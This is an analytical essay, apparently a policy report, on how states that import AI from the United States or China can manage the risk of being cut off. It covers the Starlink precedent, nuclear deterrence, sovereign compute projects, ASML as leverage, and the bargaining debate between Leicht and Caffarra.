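Using a foreign supplier can also involve a country in the wars of the supplier's home country. In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran named 18 technology companies as legitimate military targets, and its drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates that also served customers with no part in the war. Two countries at war with each other might also rent AI from the same company, and no treaty requires the company to treat them equally.

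### Starlink and the war in Ukraine

Ukraine's experience with Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, is the best-known precedent for a foreign supplier blocking a military operation. In 2022 Ukrainian sea drones carrying explosives lost their connection on the way to Russian warships in Crimea and washed ashore. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, had decided not to activate the service there. He later said he did not want his company to be complicit in a major escalation.

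Musk had refused to extend Starlink service rather than switching off existing service. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had also ordered a shutdown in parts of Ukraine during a 2022 counter-offensive, but SpaceX disputed this. Either way, a businessman's decision limited what Ukraine's army could do, and Ukraine kept using Starlink because nothing else could replace it on that scale.

Governments use the same kind of power. Gupta reports that the satellite company Planet Labs withheld images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone in 2026 at the White House's request. In March 2025 the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing intelligence with it. About a week later Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States resumed both. The Ukraine case is much better evidence of influence than the June 2026 order against Anthropic,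 because the United States wanted something from the government it cut off and got it. But the suspension also covered weapons, so it does not show what withholding intelligence alone would have achieved.

### Does better AI bring military dominance?

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even AI far beyond human ability would probably not let a state safely invade a country with nuclear weapons. He disagrees with those who expect an AI lead to become decisive because it would let the leader defeat or disarm any opponent.

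Until nuclear weapons existed, a state had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, but a nuclear-armed state can destroy them without winning a battle. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. It could still destroy a city even if AI doubled the size of the American economy.

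An attacker would have to eliminate nearly every weapon at once, in an operation it could not rehearse. Suppose a country has 40 mobile launchers and AI gives the attacker a 98 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 40 is 0.98⁴⁰, or 45 per cent. Raising the chance per launcher to 99.9 per cent increases this to 96 per cent, which still leaves a 4 per cent chance that at least one survives. The defender could also add decoys, move launchers at random or deliver a bomb by other means.

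Nuclear weapons protect few of the states that import AI, since only seven countries other than the United States and China have them. One of the seven, Britain, relies on an American base to service its missiles. Japan, Germany and South Korea depend on the United States for nuclear protection as well as for AI. Nuclear weapons also do little to deter lesser forms of pressure. If the United States cut off France's access to a chatbot, for example, France could not credibly threaten a nuclear strike in response.

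Fearon points out that conventional wars also depend on industry, because a country still has to build the weapons that AI designs and organise an army to use them. Russia is far behind in frontier AI, but by Western intelligence estimates it was making about 3 million artillery shells a year in early 2024, while the United States and Europe could make about 1.2 million for Ukraine. China makes most of the world's commercial drones and many of their parts, so leading in AI models does not automatically give the United States a lead in drones.

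Geography still matters. An army invading Taiwan would have to cross about 130 kilometres of sea, however good its planning software. AI also creates new targets, because data centres are large, fixed and hard to hide. Iran had no frontier models, but its drones could still reach Amazon's data centres.

Many military tasks do not need a frontier model. Older or smaller models can translate intercepted messages, schedule repairs and sort images. If the enemy jams a drone's radio link, the drone can use only the model it carries, which has to fit on a small chip. In 2025 the company Auterion agreed to supply Ukraine with 33,000 AI guidance kits for drones under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million, or roughly $1,500 per kit. The best models probably matter more for planning, intelligence and hacking, where an army can use large data centres far from the front.

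### Could AI weaken nuclear deterrence?

The calculation about launchers assumes that each one survives or fails independently. An attacker who broke into the system that sends launch orders might disable all of them at once. Better intelligence could also reveal the locations of mobile launchers and submarines. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that more accurate weapons and better sensors were already making nuclear forces, especially small ones, easier to destroy.

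To protect command systems from hacking, Fearon proposes isolating them thoroughly from outside networks. Isolation is not a complete defence. The Stuxnet program, discovered in 2010, reached an Iranian uranium enrichment plant with no internet connection and probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges there. But damaging one plant over many months is much easier than disabling a whole nuclear force in the same hour. On finding hidden weapons, Fearon draws on Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which argues that combining data from many sensors well enough for a perfect first strike is too complex for any computer.

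No public evidence shows that AI has disabled a nuclear command system or found a hidden force reliably enough to attack it. Governments would keep such an ability secret, so the lack of evidence does not rule it out. The cyber tests used simulated company networks, which are very different from isolated military ones. The companies' December statement was about encryption used on the internet.

Fear of such an ability could still be dangerous. In the same RAND collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its weapons.

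A less drastic response would be to build more warheads and launchers and hide them better. If India obtained the best American AI, Pakistan would have strong reasons to do this, because it relies mainly on land-based missiles and aircraft. France would have less reason, since it keeps most of its warheads for submarines, which are much harder to find.

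## What importing states can do

Few importing states could respond to a cut-off with force, so they need either a substitute for the AI they would lose or control of something the producer needs. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends that a middle power specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with the United States or China, share costs with other countries, or hedge by buying from several suppliers. A middle power could also train its own frontier model or run someone else's on domestic hardware.

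### What governments have paid for so far

Governments have mostly bought hardware. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries by June 2026, up from one in January 2023. Four-fifths of the projects launched in the first half of 2026 were for infrastructure, such as data centres. Many of these efforts are small, and 40 per cent of the countries have only one project.

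Foreign companies are disclosed partners in 63 per cent of the projects, and four-fifths of those projects involve an American company. The foreign share was 69 per cent in April and may have fallen partly because governments do not always disclose their suppliers. Nvidia supplies the processors for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. The Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed investment, though CNAS warns that its totals mix announced plans with money that governments have already spent.

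### The price of a frontier model

The most ambitious option is for importing states to build a frontier developer together. In *The Moonshot*, published days after the June 2026 order against Anthropic, Anton Leicht (2026), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, estimates that a group such as the EU, Canada and Australia could do this for about $500 billion over four years.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
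| 3 million Nvidia chips and the data centres for them | $275–300 billion |
| Subsidies and payments to keep voters' support | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing developers | $25 billion |
| Computing power until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign coding agents | $3 billion |

Leicht says his hardware figures could be wrong by a lot but should be the right order of magnitude. The total is about half a per cent of the three partners' combined GDP each year, so they could afford it. He told Reed in an interview that he expected the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay.

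The main objection is that the project would need American help to escape American control. Washington could block Nvidia from selling the chips, and American laboratories could withhold the coding agents its engineers would need at first. The United States could also retaliate with tariffs or stop sharing intelligence. Leicht doubts that any treasury would take these risks for a product with no clear market.

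No importing state has a programme on this scale. South Korea pays for competing groups of companies to develop smaller models. The country produced eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China, according to a count by its science ministry cited in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

Leicht thinks such models give little protection. If Washington withholds the best models, developers that survive by imitating them will have nothing to imitate, and if it does not, importing is cheaper. But his argument leaves out short or partial interruptions. The June order lasted 19 days, and in a stoppage that short, a country that had already installed a substitute 80 per cent as good would lose only a fifth as much as a country with no substitute. Four months earlier, Leicht himself had suggested in *Import Imperatives* that European allies keep a developer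 such as France's Mistral as a joint fallback.

### Running models on domestic hardware

The cost of running a foreign model at home depends on how a country uses it. Leicht's figures imply a price of nearly $100,000 per chip, including the data centre, and each of Nvidia's 2026 chips is equivalent to almost four H100s on average. At that price, the hypothetical country with 20 million office workers could provide chatbots for all of them with about $300 million of hardware. Agents that worked all day would need about $30 billion, and the country would have to spend much of that again as the chips aged.

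India has followed this route at low cost. In 2024 its government approved about $1.25 billion over five years for a national AI programme, which rents processors to researchers and start-ups at subsidised prices. India now has 11 sovereign AI projects, more than any other country in the CNAS index.

Japan's Noetra venture is more specialised, developing models for robots and industrial machinery. It has 44 investors, including the bank MUFG. Its planned computing cluster will use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, which would cost at least $2.5 billion at the price Leicht gives. Brookings points out that using Nvidia's chips will keep the cluster exposed to American law.

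Governments that want data centres quickly may gain more from fast permits and grid connections than from subsidies. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calculates that a one-year delay costs an American data centre more than a doubling of electricity prices would, and about three times as much as moderate tariffs on its servers. Computing equipment makes up most of the cost of a data centre and costs about the same everywhere, so cheap land or labour makes little difference.

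A domestic model can be useful without matching frontier models. Switzerland trained its Apertus model from scratch, and the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents. The adapted version translates them better than Llama Scout, an open-weight model from Meta.

### Sharing the cost

The EU is the largest group of countries that already pools money for AI. In February 2025 it announced a plan to raise €20 billion for AI "gigafactories", very large data centres meant for training advanced models. In July 2026 the European Commission opened a tender offering up to €10 billion of public money for up to seven sites, with the aim of attracting at least €20 billion from private investors.

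The full €30 billion is about 5 per cent of what five American companies expected to invest in 2026. At Leicht's price, it would buy about 360,000 chips, enough to run all-day agents for perhaps 24 million of the EU's more than 200 million workers.

Brookings blames Europe's slow progress on rivalry between member states over who will host the computing, whose company will lead and who will get the jobs. Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea share the cost of large training runs, computing and testing, while each country builds its own applications. Their governments would also commit to buying from one another's companies. Brookings estimates that this would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, and concedes that the most plausible European and national funds could provide only tens of billions.

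### The terms the Emirates accepted

The United Arab Emirates has probably gained more from alignment than any other importing state. Its leading AI company, G42, had already given up its Chinese partners when the Emirates reached a broader agreement with the Trump administration in May 2025. The two governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and the White House listed several Emirati commitments:

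- to align national-security rules more closely with American ones
- to prevent the diversion of American technology to others
- to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates

At Leicht's prices, the Emirates would have to finance about $250 billion of American data centres to match the whole campus, which is nearly half of their annual GDP. They would own at least some of what they financed, which would make much of the spending an investment rather than a fee.

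Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. G42 then waited six months for permission. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, provided it met strict security and reporting requirements.

Chatham House calls the Emirates a valued partner rather than a vassal, because they used their capital, energy and location to get good terms. It also warns that an aligned country has few options if its patron's priorities change. The agreement did not exempt the Emirates from the June 2026 order. Hosting American data centres has also become more dangerous since Iranian drones hit some of them in March 2026.

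Few countries have as much to offer. The rest can apply for American help through the American AI Exports Program, which opened to applications in April 2026. According to CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), the program lets groups of American companies seek federal support to sell complete packages of AI technology abroad. The Atlantic Council says it also plans to finance purchases and combine partner countries' leading AI companies with American technology.

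Forethought suggests that middle powers host secure data centres in return for guaranteed access, and buy shares in frontier companies. Shares would return some of the profits if AI became expensive, but would not keep a service running. Forethought also recommends using AI heavily, because the supplier would then lose more from a cut-off. This is risky for a country without a good substitute, since it would also lose more.

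### Buying from rivals at once

Chatham House gives Japan as an example of hedging. Japan relies on Nvidia and American cloud companies for computing and frontier models, but it also works with domestic firms and invests in Japanese-language models for government services.

Hedging is a form of insurance, so its value depends on the risk of a cut-off. In the earlier example, a country paying 6 units a year for AI loses 24 units in the first year of a cut-off if it is unprepared, and 12 if it has already installed a substitute 80 per cent as good. Being prepared therefore saves 12 units. If the risk of a cut-off is 5 per cent a year, that is worth 0.6 units a year, or a tenth of the country's AI bill. At a risk of 1 per cent, it is worth a fiftieth of the bill.

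Chinese open-weight models make it easier for importing states to protect themselves against losing access to foreign AI. Alibaba's Qwen models are now the basis of national projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates. The Emirates has kept using Chinese models even though it gave up Chinese investments and equipment to get American chips.

The political risk could be greater than the financial cost. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain partnership that the EU had joined in late June. The draft says recipients cannot combine it with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Its immediate target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but Brookings notes that the wording could also cover a project middle powers ran among themselves. Reuters could not determine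 whether the department would send the letter.

### What four importers gained

| Importer | What it has gained | What it still imports |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Licences for advanced chips, large American-backed data centres | Chips, frontier models and much of the expertise to run its cloud |
| EU | Shared supercomputers, a tender for gigafactories, a domestic developer in Mistral | Most AI chips, cloud services and frontier models |
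| India | Subsidised computing for researchers and start-ups, models for Indian languages | Chips, frontier models and most of its cloud computing |
| Japan | A national programme for industrial AI, built on its strength in robotics | Nvidia chips, American cloud services and frontier models |

The Emirates obtained the most computing power for their size, but accepted the most explicit conditions. Japan has the best chance of selling something that American AI companies need, since it already makes equipment and materials for chip factories. None of the four could replace American chips within a few years.

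### ASML as a test of leverage

ASML, the Dutch supplier of chipmaking machines, is the strongest chokepoint that any importing state holds. The Netherlands could stop ASML from exporting its most advanced machines, or from sending the spare parts and engineers that keep existing machines running. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan if China invaded.

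A ban on new machines would work slowly. If chipmakers own 350 machines and normally add 50 a year, a one-year ban would leave them with 350 instead of 400, or 12.5 per cent fewer. Chip production would fall later still, because new machines take months to install. Withdrawing parts and engineers would cause damage much sooner. But most of the machines are in Taiwan and South Korea, so the Dutch would first hurt countries they would want as allies, and then every buyer of advanced chips, including European ones.

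Washington could retaliate faster. ASML cannot complete its best machines without light sources made in California, and American export rules cover some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology. Brookings adds that the United States could impose tariffs on chips and chipmaking equipment, put conditions on AI chip sales, or apply pressure through its security relationships. The Dutch air force, for example, flies American F-35s.

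A dispute in the autumn of 2025 shows how much the ability to withstand retaliation matters. In October China announced broad export controls on rare earths, metals that many industries need. Three weeks later the United States agreed to suspend for a year a rule that extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China suspended the new controls. China could risk retaliation because it has a huge economy and does not depend on American protection.

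The Netherlands did less well against China. On 30 September the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and European carmakers began to run short of chips. The Dutch minister suspended his order after seven weeks, once China had started to allow exports again.

The Dutch position is therefore better for defending an existing supply than for winning large concessions. Leicht would use ASML's machines as a "coercion shield" for his frontier project, demanding only that Washington keep allowing chip sales. Nvidia depends on factories that use ASML's machines, so the threat would also give it a reason to lobby for the project.

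The leverage would probably last into the early 2030s. Epoch AI expects no Chinese equivalent of ASML's machines before then, and an American rival would have to match their German-made mirrors and ASML's decades of assembly experience. But using the leverage would make it end sooner, because Washington would have a strong reason to fund a replacement.

A coalition would be harder to punish than the Netherlands alone. According to guywj's *The Future's Not Set*, Judith Dada proposed in the *Economist* that countries combine ASML's machines with South Korean memory, Japanese chipmaking equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British expertise. The United States could break up such a group by offering one member a better deal, as it could with Leicht's frontier project.

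Countries without a chokepoint would need a long time to create one. Vietnam wants to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing from 1 to 8 per cent in ten years, according to the Bennett School (2026). A larger share would bring in money, but customers could easily do without a supplier that has 8 per cent of the market.

### Leicht and Caffarra on bargaining for access

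Leicht thinks the frontier project is unlikely to happen, so he advises most middle powers to bargain for American models. In *Import Imperatives*, he separates three risks that call for different precautions. If suppliers raise prices, customers need software that works with several models. If suppliers ration scarce computing, customers need contracts for computing in several countries and some capacity at home. If suppliers cut off access, governments need secure domestic systems for their most important work and a weaker model to fall back on.

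Leicht wants governments to negotiate framework agreements with AI developers that also set conditions for private customers. In return, middle powers could offer what stays scarce when AI makes intellectual work abundant. He told Reed that an AI model may design a drug or a robot, but somebody still has to test the drug and build the factory.

The competition economist Cristina Caffarra thinks this would probably lead to capture. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (October 2026), she attacked a later essay by Leicht that proposed combining American models with European factories and industrial data. She accepts that AI could greatly improve European industry, but asks who will own the models and computing this depends on and who will keep the profits.

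A month later, Caffarra's *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* described how she expects the trap to work. To be useful to a manufacturer, a model would need access to the company's designs, prices, customer contracts and correspondence. Once the company had built its work around that model and its supplier's computing, it could no longer leave, and the supplier could demand better terms. She thinks contracts would not prevent this, because they rarely hold when circumstances change.

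In a simple bargaining model, a factory and the supplier of an American AI model together create 100 units of value. The factory could make 60 with an open-weight model instead, and the supplier could earn 10 elsewhere. If they split the remaining 30 equally, each gets 15 more than its alternative, so the factory gets 75 and the supplier 25.

If the factory integrates the American model so deeply that switching would cost it 40, its alternative is worth only 20. If the supplier can reopen the contract, the same method gives the factory 55 and the supplier 45. The factory would have done better to use the open-weight model from the start. If switching cost only 10, the factory would still get 70. In this example, the factory does better with the American model as long as switching costs less than 30.

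Caffarra is right that leverage before a deal is a poor guide to leverage afterwards. The June order also supports her doubts about contracts. Her main precedent is app stores, on which European companies built businesses and then had to accept the terms of two American owners. The comparison is weaker for AI models so far, because several American developers and the publishers of Chinese open-weight models compete for the same customers.

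Caffarra instead proposes that Europe build its own stack, which would give its factories a better outside option. But for years that stack would run on American chips, so it would reduce dependence on model developers and cloud companies more than dependence on Washington. Leicht's plan would give European firms better models sooner. The plan would be much safer if governments supported joint projects only when the factory kept control of its industrial data and proved each year that it could switch models.

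Leicht and Caffarra both have a stake in the debate. Leicht co-wrote a report on how the US government could promote AI exports to its allies, and Caffarra helped start EuroStack, a campaign for European digital infrastructure.

### Which strategy suits which future

Winter-Levy and his co-authors describe four possible worlds, based on how fast the frontier advances and how large the frontier premium is. Each world has its own best strategy.

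| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

One paper describes a scenario, Chokepoint World, in which the United States has the most reason to restrict its best models. The paper suggests that the best option for some middle powers in this scenario may be to hold a position in the supply chain that they can use to secure access to those models. It finds such positions valuable in almost every future it considers.

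If progress is slow and the premium large, a government would want to be a favoured customer, but it would have time to build a substitute, as Europe did with satellite navigation. If progress is fast and the premium small, nearly everyone could get excellent AI, so the main task would be to reorganise work quickly and find enough computing power to run AI agents. Leicht warns that laws protecting existing jobs could then make firms uncompetitive and cause larger lay-offs later. If progress is slow and the premium small, training people to use cheap models would bring better returns than a national frontier project.

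Late 2026 has features of more than one of these scenarios. Progress is fast, but the best closed models have only a small advantage over open-weight models for much office work and a larger one for hacking. A government can therefore use open-weight models in its tax office while it bargains for access to the best closed models for its cyber defenders.

Brookings recommends keeping alternatives only at selected layers of the AI stack, such as models, data and the ability to move work between clouds. It would focus on hospitals, power grids, railways, ports and other systems where buyers care more about who controls the technology than about its price. China installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so middle powers would probably lose if they competed on price. The strategy works best when the alternatives cost only slightly more and an ordinary model is good enough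 for the task, such as running a port. In Chokepoint World, it would keep essential services running but would not give a country the best AI for defence or research.

Chatham House's approaches also suit different conditions. Specialising is most useful when the premium is large, because the country then has something to trade for access. Hedging works better when the premium is small and suppliers are easy to replace. Aligning makes most sense for countries that face serious security threats or have little technical capacity. Sharing makes it harder for a producer to isolate one country.

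### Betting on a patron or seeking a halt

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) is much more pessimistic. It predicts that continued research by the superpowers will produce AI strong enough to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. Middle powers could not win the race to build such AI and mostly could not stop it alone. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a superpower by withholding supplies, but the superpower would probably build its own supply chain within a few years.

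Middle powers might ally themselves with one superpower and hope that it wins, a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". The superpower would have to develop the decisive AI first, keep it under control and avoid an extremely destructive war. It would then have to respect its ally's sovereignty, even though the ally could no longer force it to. If each of these four steps had a 70 per cent chance of success, given success in the earlier ones, the strategy would have about a 24 per cent chance of succeeding.

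The argument assumes that AI will give one state overwhelming power. If nuclear weapons, factories and geography continue to limit what the leading state can do, as James Fearon expects, middle powers will keep some bargaining power and their choice of patron will be easier to reverse. Buying American AI today is also a much smaller commitment than choosing a patron, because a customer can still hold Chinese model weights and contracts with European suppliers.

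Under a follow-up proposal from the same group, middle powers would sign a binding agreement to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence, without waiting for the superpowers to cooperate. This would give countries that cannot build frontier AI a role other than choosing a winner. But they would be using the same chokepoints to demand far more than Leicht does. He wants Washington to keep selling chips, whereas a halt would require the United States and China to give up a technology that both consider central to their power. Any country that left the agreement could also sell them what the others were withholding.
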